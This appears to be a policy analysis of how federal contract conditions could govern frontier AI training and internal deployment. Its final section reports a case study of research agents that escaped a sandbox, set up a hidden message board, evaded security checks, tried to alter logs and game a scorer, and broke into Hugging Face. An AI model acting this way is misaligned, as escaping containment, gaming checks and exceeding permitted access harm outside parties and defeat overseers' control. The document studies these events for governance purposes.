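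Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new one alongside the old, for 30 days if it is a major version and 15 days if it is a minor one. The contractor must also tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the product's guardrails. Zava points out that this notice may therefore come after the change has taken effect. The government can suspend its use of the model at any time.

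### A contractor's internal systems

The clause is "self-deleting" when LLM use is limited to the contractor's internal systems, meaning it drops out of the contract by its own terms. This exclusion reverses the March draft, which, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, covered contractors that used AI tools internally during contract work. For instance, a consulting firm whose staff use Claude to organize their notes would have had to comply under that draft, but generally does not under the final text as long as the government neither receives nor uses the tool.

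The clause can cover the model a frontier developer sells but not the models it uses internally. Suppose OpenAI sells ChatGPT to an agency and uses an unreleased model to write the training code for its successor. The clause applies to ChatGPT but not to the unreleased model, because that model is not part of the purchase and handles no government data.

If GSA deleted the exclusion, the clause would still not cover most internal deployment. The March draft had no such exclusion, and it covered only AI that a contractor provided or used in performing the contract. A research model would have fallen outside that draft too, unless the developer had used it for the government's work.

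Will reports that a contracting officer can identify internal tools to which the clause should still apply. An officer might do this if, for example, a contractor's internal model were reading agency files. The officer could perhaps also identify a research model, but that would achieve little, because most of the clause's duties concern data that such a model does not have.

### Frontier harms

GSA wrote the clause to protect data. In its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments on "basic safeguarding of data" within LLMs, and it used the same words in the clause's new title. Venable suspected that the title was partly a rebranding, since many terms still controlled the system itself. But no term in the March draft, or in the accounts of the final text by Wiley, Will and Zava, requires a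 developer to test for dangerous capabilities, secure its base model's weights or prepare for a loss of control.

The clause helps prevent weight theft only for models customized for the government. A fine-tuned copy can have nearly all the abilities of the base model, so deleting it at the end of a contract removes one thing a thief could steal. But the developer keeps the base model, and if someone copied its weights without touching government data, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the incident to GSA.

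The terms on agents come a little closer to addressing loss of control. The contractor must provide, through a documented interface, a summary of an agent's recorded intermediate actions and the sources it retrieved. An agency could use this summary to spot an agent that had exceeded its instructions. However, the summary is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", and it covers only steps that the system records. The summary also would not show an agency what a different model was doing inside the developer.

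The government may also run its own automated tests for "safety" and any other factor it chooses. It could check whether the product helps with weapons or cyberattacks, although the clause requires no one to do so. These tests run on the product as configured for government users, with its filters in place, so they would show what an agency employee could get out of it. A developer looking for dangerous abilities would also want to test the model without those filters.

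The clause also gives the government no right to test a model before its public release. If it had been in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an agency using an older model could have expected 30 days with Astra before losing the old one, but the public could already have had Astra by then.

Training is the only early stage the clause addresses. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the LLM to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The June draft was more intrusive, forbidding them to introduce partisan judgments through their choice of training data or through fine-tuning. GSA was evidently willing to regulate training when the aim was accuracy or political neutrality. The lack of similar terms on dangerous capabilities therefore reflects the clause's purpose more than any limit on what a contract can require.

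The March draft allowed duties to be added later. It required commercial efforts to ensure that an AI system implemented, on request and as far as possible, any OMB directives on AI issued during the contract. A new memorandum on weapons or hacking could therefore have changed the terms for a model that an agency was already using. But GSA would have needed a company-wide condition to cover a model that no agency had bought.

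## Proposals to make safety reviews a condition of federal contracts

On May 11, 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to President Trump about a reported plan to screen frontier models before public release. ARI wanted federal contracts to depend on passing the screening, which would use the government's buying power for a much broader purpose than GSA's clause does. A company could lose federal contracts because its model was too good at hacking, even if it handled agency documents perfectly.

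### The ARI letter

ARI proposed selecting companies for review by size. A developer would be covered if it had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or if it earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Affiliates would count together, so that a company couldn't avoid review by splitting itself up. The letter cites *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues that frontier laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which SB 53's fullest duties don't cover.

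The review would begin with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. ARI listed other subjects for officials to consider as "additional areas of interest and potential review", including deception of overseers, self-replication and AI that does AI research on its own. "High impact internal deployment" appears only in that list.

ARI recommended the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, as the source of technical expertise. To qualify for federal contracts, a company would need to complete an evaluation based on CAISI's methods and receive a "greenlight for release." ARI also suggested mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act, which does not require a contract.

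A developer would need a greenlight only to release a model, so the condition would have little effect before then. If it had been in force in August 2026, OpenAI would have needed a greenlight before releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, but it could have kept training the model, testing it and using it internally for as long as it liked. A research model would never need a greenlight. ARI would select companies by size and spending but review only the models they were about to release.

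The letter doesn't specify what a company would lose if its model failed the review. If the government only declined to buy that model, the condition would be a tested requirement on the product being sold. If the company lost all its federal contracts, the condition would apply to the whole company, because it would lose its government business if it released a failed model to the public. Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) describes the plan as withholding contracts "from those that fail review", which could mean either the models or the companies.

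ARI recognized that a check at release would come too late for some harms, such as unauthorized users gaining access to Mythos. It called for incident reporting, including reports of near misses, whether or not a model had been released. California's SB 53 would miss many of these events because an incident usually has to involve an injury or a catastrophe to be covered. This reporting is the part of ARI's letter that best covers unreleased models, but ARI recommended it alongside the review and did not propose making contracts depend on it.

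ARI has since paid more attention to companies' internal use of AI. In October it proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary testing

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, three weeks after ARI's letter. It set up a voluntary process that is not tied to federal contracts. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". The order does not provide for a similar test of loss of control or of help with biological weapons.

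A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", organizations that get early access to strengthen their defenses. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model.

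The process can begin somewhat earlier than ARI's, since a developer can come forward while a model is still in development. But the 30 days count back from a planned release to outside partners, so a company that intended to keep a model for its own staff would have no date to count from.

The government already had access to some unreleased models. CAISI and its predecessor had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements dating from 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. The order gave the NSA the decision about which models to cover, although the standards institute that houses CAISI is consulted. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government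 put the order into effect.

### How procurement could make testing compulsory

Tillipman argues that the order can disclaim a licensing system because procurement can do the compelling. She has criticized regulation by contract as a poor way to control how the government uses AI, but she considers it very effective at getting suppliers to do what the government wants. She describes three ways it could turn voluntary testing into a requirement:

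- **Legislation.** Congress can tell agencies what to buy. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires them to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, so vendors that want federal business must document that their products comply.
- **Formal executive action.** A president can issue an order, which the White House budget office and the agencies then translate into contract clauses. The order against "woke AI" took this route. The Department of Energy now treats compliance with its principles as material to winning a contract and being paid.
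- **Informal pressure from agencies.** An agency can give a bidder a higher score for having taken part in testing, or count participation when it judges whether a company is a responsible contractor. This needs no new law or government-wide rule.

The informal route can lead to the formal ones. FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use, began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them and was later written into statute. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information and is now enforceable through a contract clause. Tillipman expects AI testing to follow a similar course because few agencies can judge a frontier model's hacking abilities themselves. If a company has completed the government's process, a nervous buyer can cite that to justify the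 purchase.

Her argument also extends to developers that never sign a federal contract. If a software company sold an agency a tool built on another developer's model, a flow-down clause could require the company to pass testing terms on to that developer. Even without such a clause, the company would have a strong reason to ask for those terms, because it could be liable under the False Claims Act. A small company might have trouble imposing terms on OpenAI, but a large cloud provider could probably do so.

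Tillipman makes a convincing case that testing could become compulsory without a law that calls it a license. But her main precedents support a narrower conclusion about which models the testing could cover. Section 508 governs the technology an agency buys, and FedRAMP governs the cloud services it uses. CMMC reaches further into a contractor's business, but only to systems that handle certain government information. OpenAI could satisfy all three while running a dangerous model on research servers that held no federal data.

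#### Spillover to commercial products

Federal contract terms can change products that the government never buys. Tillipman explains that under Section 508, vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Other large customers then began asking for the same documentation as the government.

Frontier models seem well suited to this kind of spillover because training a separate model for the government would be very expensive. If agencies bought only models that had passed a test for weapons assistance, the public would probably get tested models too.

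Spillover from federal contract requirements would be much weaker for models used only inside a developer. It depends on one version being cheaper to run than two, but AI companies already keep less restricted versions for their own staff. OpenAI could add a federally required filter to ChatGPT and leave the helpful-only version on its research servers unchanged. Better protection of model weights is more likely to extend to internal models because products and unreleased models may share the same storage.

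#### A memorandum on company conduct

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum that comes closer to a company-wide condition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the heads of defense, intelligence and other agencies with national security systems to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This also applies to work the companies do as subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year each.

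The policies mostly protect the government's freedom to use AI. One calls for ensuring that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without federal knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the termination rule as largely a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, but only if national security agencies adopt it.

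NSPM-11 shows that a president is willing to judge suppliers by their conduct, although the conduct is mainly placing limits on the government. A later president could use the same wording to end contracts with companies that repeatedly let models escape during testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the current policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

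### What became of the framework

The government finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials discussed it with leading AI companies at the White House. The companies there agreed to the framework, but the administration did not publish it.

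Most of what is known about the White House's AI vetting plan comes from people familiar with the talks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the plan covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, although one source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models would be exempt.

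Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. That makes sense for a test of what customers will get, because a developer may change a model considerably before launch. It also means the company may have used the model internally for weeks or months by the time the government sees it.

Under one reported term, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use of it. For up to 30 days, the framework might therefore restrict internal use more than SB 53 does. But the restriction would begin only once the model was nearly ready for release, and it would not apply to a model the company never submitted.

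Outside groups have tried to get the full text of the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for records in September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter that month asking Trump to release the framework. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

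Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that, according to the government's index, 28 of the 30 records are messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated June 25, more than a month before the framework was complete. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the next day and, at the government's request, first gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. The index doesn't identify the models, but the timing suggests that officials were already approving who could have early access.

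The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is that the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, which it argues frightened other developers into cooperating. If so, the framework became partly compulsory within weeks, as Tillipman had expected, but through a different power. None of the framework's reported terms makes federal contracts conditional on taking part.

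Congress may add its own conditions. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill focuses on commercial models that the department already uses.

### Precedents for governing the whole company

Several older contract conditions went well beyond the goods the government bought, and some lasted for decades. President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 prohibited most federal contractors from discriminating in employment. It normally covered the whole company, so a manufacturer that sold trucks to the Army also had to comply at a plant that made only family cars. Contractors could ask to exempt facilities with no connection to their federal work. Larger contractors had to write affirmative action plans, and a Labor Department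 office could inspect their records. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers workers with disabilities, originally required contractors to take affirmative action only when "employing persons to carry out" a federal contract. Congress deleted those words in 1992, which extended the duty to a contractor's workforce generally. GSA could not widen its AI clause as easily, but a statute could similarly apply a safety duty to every frontier model a supplier trains.

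President Carter's wage and price standards are an even closer parallel to voluntary AI testing. In 1978 Carter asked businesses to limit increases in pay and prices to slow inflation. The standards were voluntary for most companies, but Carter ordered agencies to require compliance from those with federal contracts above $5 million. Labor unions sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), reasoning that it could help hold down the government's own costs.

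Part B of Section 889 bars suppliers from federal contracts if they use listed Chinese equipment, even outside federal work. It has the advantage that Congress passed it and it is in force. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas rejected a constitutional challenge from Huawei, one of the companies the section names.

Part B also has two gaps that an AI condition would need to close. First, it applies to the legal entity that signs the contract, but not automatically to its parent or affiliates. The Pentagon's $200 million AI agreement of June 2025 was with a unit called OpenAI Public Sector LLC, so a condition that applied only to that unit might not cover the part of the company that trains models. Second, Part B doesn't extend to subcontractors, so a similar AI condition wouldn't cover a developer that sold only through another company.

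### Limits set by the courts

A president who sets contract conditions without a specific statute usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president issue policies to make government purchasing economical and efficient. In *Kahn*, the court required a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, between a condition and those aims. The courts have never settled how close the link must be.

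Courts divided sharply over President Biden's September 2021 order requiring COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees who worked on federal contracts or shared a workplace with those who did. Biden argued that fewer sick workers would mean fewer delays and lower costs. Appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits kept the order blocked for those who had challenged it. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the 1949 procurement act concerns the government's efficiency as a buyer and does not let a president make contractors' own operations more efficient. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits wanted clearer permission from Congress for such a significant policy.

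In April 2023 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the order, ruling that a president may set terms for those who choose to sell to the government. Biden withdrew the mandate the next month, and the court later vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

These rulings did not end company-wide conditions. In February 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld Biden's $15 minimum wage for workers on federal contracts, even though it had rejected the vaccine mandate. Wages are directly part of a contractor's price, while a vaccination stays with an employee outside working hours. A rule on training runs falls between the two, because it governs a company's operations but would often have little to do with the price of a federal contract.

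Flow-down has limits too. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit refused to apply the equal employment order to an insurer that sold workers' compensation policies to federal contractors. The insurer had no federal contract, and the court thought its connection to federal procurement was too remote. A developer whose model runs inside an agency's software is much more closely involved in federal work than the insurer was. But if a contractor only used the model to draft its own emails, the developer would have a good argument that the review requirement shouldn't apply to it either.

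Even a statute must respect constitutional rights. Randy Kozel, a law professor, notes that most, but not all, conditions on government benefits are lawful, and that ordinary contract principles don't fully explain the difference. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, 6 to 2, a law that denied HIV/AIDS funding to organizations without a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The government could decide which activities to pay for but could not use the money to control an organization's speech outside the funded program.

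That case limits what an AI condition could require a company to say it believes. For example, a court would probably strike down a rule that suppliers must publicly agree that frontier AI threatens human survival. A requirement to isolate test servers should be easier to defend because it governs conduct, although a developer might argue that training a model is a form of expression.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) also helps the government. Law schools had challenged a statute under which an entire university could lose federal funding if one part of the university denied military recruiters equal access. The Court unanimously upheld the statute, reasoning that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if Congress could impose the same requirement directly.

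### A condition on training and internal deployment

A condition that covered the earliest stages might apply to any company with more than $10 million in federal AI contracts and to its affiliates. It would cover every frontier model they train, whether or not they plan to sell it. The table lists possible terms and how each relates to what the government buys.

| Term | Main stage covered | Connection to a federal purchase |
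|---|---|---|
| Isolate any model that has hacking tools during training or tests | Training and internal testing | Close if the model will become a product; remote for a research model |
| Test for dangerous abilities before wide use by staff | Internal deployment | Close if the model helps write or train a product |
| Protect the weights from the first saved copy | All stages | Close if thieves could use them to attack a product agencies rely on |
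| Report escapes and weight theft within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt | All stages | Close if the same systems serve agencies |
| Give government assessors access to records and models | All stages | Depends on the term they are checking |
| Certify compliance each year | All stages | Makes a false promise easier to punish |

These terms would have covered Astra in the weeks before its release, as well as research models that OpenAI never intended to sell.

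#### In court

If Congress wrote these terms into a statute, courts would probably uphold them. Congress can regulate AI companies directly under its power over interstate commerce, so *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* would support a condition with the same content. Requiring confidential reports to officials would also raise fewer free-speech problems than requiring public statements about risk. But a Congress willing to pass this condition could impose the same duties through an ordinary law that also covers companies without federal contracts. The condition would be useful mainly if lawmakers could agree on spending rules but not on regulation.

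An executive order would be harder to defend. The government's best argument is that today's internal model helps build the product an agency will buy next year. A compromised model could corrupt its successor, and the agency would then pay for software nobody could trust. That connection is at least as direct as the one between Carter's wage standards and the price of federal supplies.

The argument is much weaker for a research model that never contributes to a product. The government could reply that a serious incident might bankrupt a supplier or force it to suspend service, but that reasoning could justify almost any rule about a company's conduct. Judges who followed the Sixth Circuit would probably reject the condition, at least for such models. A careful drafter would make the research terms severable, so a court could strike them down and leave the others in force.

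A single agency would have the weakest case for requiring safety reviews that extend beyond the product it is buying. Federal competition law allows restrictive terms only as far as they are necessary to meet an agency's needs or are authorized by law. An agency buying a chatbot could plausibly demand evidence that the chatbot's weights are secure, but it would struggle to explain why it needed control over an unrelated experiment. A losing bidder could challenge the requirement.

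#### Checking compliance

Contracting officers lack the expertise to inspect a training run, so the government would need specialist assessors. CAISI is the obvious candidate because it has tested unreleased models. But its work has focused on what models can do, and this condition would also require checking servers, access logs and staff behavior. Tillipman thinks CAISI lacks the resources and legal backing even for a larger role in testing. She recommends that it publish common standards and accredit outside assessors, with the NSA supplying classified information about threats.

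The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and work with defense agencies. Because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, they don't depend on fees from AI developers, unlike the auditors that developers will hire under Illinois law.

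Qualified assessors could still be scarce. Most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Assessors would also have to learn which models exist before inspecting them. A company could be required to list every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and assessors could compare the list with its computing records. They would be more likely to miss a small research model with dangerous skills, because it would stand out less in those records.

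Yearly certification would help by giving employees something specific to challenge under the False Claims Act, such as a required test the company skipped. But employees can report only what they notice, and a model that hides its abilities might deceive them too.

#### If a supplier preferred to leave

Tillipman observes that contractors rarely walk away from the government. Instead, they lobby and sue over the terms. Defense contractors narrowed CMMC this way and delayed it for years. Technology companies have reportedly taken a similar approach to AI safety. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker 2026) describes them pitching ideas in August so that federal contracts would continue.

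However, the disputed terms have mostly concerned products, and a condition on training could cost a frontier developer much more. Federal work is a small part of these companies' revenue, while a month's delay to an important training run could put a developer behind its competitors in all its markets. If the delay cost more than a year of federal business was worth, the developer would have a financial reason to give up that business. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use shows that at least one leading developer has been willing to do so.

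A company might also try to stay in the federal market without accepting the condition, for example by selling through a cloud provider or spinning off its research into a separate company. Flow-down terms and a broad definition of affiliates would close some of these routes, but they could lead a cloud provider to drop the developer's models from its federal service.

The government might then give way first. NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay" and warns against dependence on single vendors. If two of the leading developers refused the condition, agencies would have to use weaker models or rely heavily on whoever remained. Officials would face strong pressure to waive the condition, and a waiver would leave the developer's training runs unchanged.

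The threat of losing contracts would therefore work best on companies that value federal business highly and would find the safety measures fairly cheap. Isolating test servers might be cheap enough for a large developer that wants to keep major defense contracts. Pausing a training run for a month probably would not be, and a company that chose to continue the run could leave the federal market without breaking any contract.

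## The Hugging Face breach by an OpenAI research model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Agents are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was running many of them at once, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. The breach is the clearest case so far of a frontier model that was not for sale harming an outside company.

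### From training to the intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to training runs that began in May and June for several research models, none meant for the public. It attributes most of the activity to one it calls Internal Model 1. In many training tasks, OpenAI had not given agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other. The agents found ways to get both, and turned an internal software service into a message board.

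| Date in 2026 | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Training | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | Training | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around this time |
| June 27 | Testing | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| July 5 | Testing | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage |
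| July 7 | Testing | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Testing | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| July 9 | Testing | Hugging Face's record of the attack begins |
| July 11–13 | Testing | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Response | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | Response | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity in its research systems |
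| July 20 | Response | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| July 21 | Response | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

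The damage occurred during testing, although early signs had appeared in training. In July, OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most the models could do. A few employees also used Internal Model 1 for research, but that use did not lead to the breach.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though other staff had seen it in late May and again in June. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

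### What the agents accessed and what it cost

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems, downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data and posted part of that data on public pages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that people download from the site. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

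On July 28, OpenAI (2026) added to its disclosure that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents attacked OpenAI itself too, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On July 19, a different internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

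Nobody was injured, and the known harm is mostly lost staff time and delay. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters, of a kind OpenAI had removed from the attacking models, blocked the material. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers.

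OpenAI reports that its response caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research." Besides the two-week pause in new training, it stopped all training and use of Internal Model 1 and the models derived from it on July 25, and it put the weights in restricted storage.

The company also changed how it runs research:

- It is cutting research systems off from the internet more strictly and adding separate layers of isolation around risky tests.
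- Automated monitors must now read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing.
- After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- New training rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved that monitoring knowing what had happened, so it may work less well in a different incident.

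### How training contributed

OpenAI's investigation found that training may have reinforced the behavior behind the breach. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to get the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced this way of cheating.

During one training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents increasingly probed systems outside their assigned tasks and shared data with each other through channels they were not supposed to use. OpenAI does not claim that this training caused the breach, but the pattern fits what happened in July, when agents that had been trained while the first message board existed soon found a way to build another.

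The test also put pressure on the agents. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained Internal Model 1 to be persistent and let some agents work far longer than it allows customers' agents to work. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

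METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. They identified about 1,200 agents on the board and found that 700 took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent found its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

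Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and left the board. Another was unsure whether it had permission, but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO." A safeguard that relies on each agent's judgment is weak if one agent can persuade another to ignore its doubts.

Mission Local reports that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. It gives the period they studied as June 26 to July 13, while Forlini gives July 7 to July 13. Neither period includes late May, when OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet.

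### The smaller role of GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part. One of its agents repeated an attack that Internal Model 1 had developed, and ran commands on another Hugging Face server. When that agent tried to go further into the system, Hugging Face's controls stopped it. Other GPT-5.6 agents read private data, and one copied some of it into a public dataset.

The copies in the test had fewer safeguards than the product. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A customer using the same model would therefore have been much less likely to see this behavior.

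### Whether a purchase condition could have applied

Federal customers got GPT-5.6, one of the two models involved, on July 10, a day before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI never sold the other model, Internal Model 1, and never planned to.

No product term governed the test of either model. GSA's AI clause was not yet final, but even the final version would have made no difference, because OpenAI's test was not part of a government purchase.

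A stricter product term would have had the same problem. If an agency had required GPT-5.6 to refuse all help with hacking, OpenAI could have supplied a model that met the requirement while testing an unfiltered copy in its laboratory. The agency would probably want that testing, because a test with the filters on gives little information about what the model could do if someone got around them. A contract that banned unfiltered testing could leave both the buyer and the developer knowing less about the danger.

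OpenAI was already a federal supplier, so a company-wide condition could have applied if it covered the part of the company that trains models. Whether it would have prevented the breach depends on what it required.

A promise to isolate dangerous tests might have changed little. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed it was secure, so it could have certified compliance in good faith. The agents then found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about. Requiring several independent barriers would have been better, although an assessor would have needed considerable skill to judge whether they were independent.

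Mandatory monitoring looks more useful. OpenAI already monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach. A condition requiring monitoring of every model with access to tools would have covered those tests without anyone having to predict the particular flaw.

A duty to report escapes within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, might have given the government the earliest warning. If the 72 hours had started when the internal team noticed unauthorized internet access, a report would have been due around the end of May, six weeks before the break-in. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what that team had seen, and a reporting rule works only if employees recognize an event as reportable and pass it on. The government would also have needed someone who could see why a few strange messages between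 agents mattered.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's SB 53 was in force throughout, and its general duties don't depend on a sale. But Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury or a catastrophe, so they clearly did not apply. One of those three, loss of control, otherwise fits what happened well.

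The only remaining ground for a mandatory report was deception of the developer, which counts only if it gets around controls or monitoring, demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied each part of this definition to the breach and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

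They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports strengthened the case that they had. OpenAI found that agents had tried to erase or alter records of their actions, although mostly to fool the automated scorer. None of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors read. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood also found agents evading automated security checks at both companies. Fooling a scorer may not count as subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring", but evading its security checks seems much closer to doing so.

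Arnold and Llerena point out that the law's exclusion for evaluations covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior in question. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better. The events of late May are even harder to exclude because they happened during training.

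The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm, while this breach did limited financial damage and was far from causing mass casualties. But OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" about loss of control. With the August evidence, California could plausibly have argued that the event was reportable, but Snow had rejected that view 16 days before the reports came out.

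It makes little sense for a basic report to depend on this question. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often need the details of an incident before they can tell whether a model deceived anyone or how much the risk has grown. Under SB 53, the company makes that judgment first, so officials may never hear about an incident it considers too minor. The New York and Illinois laws will have the same gap.

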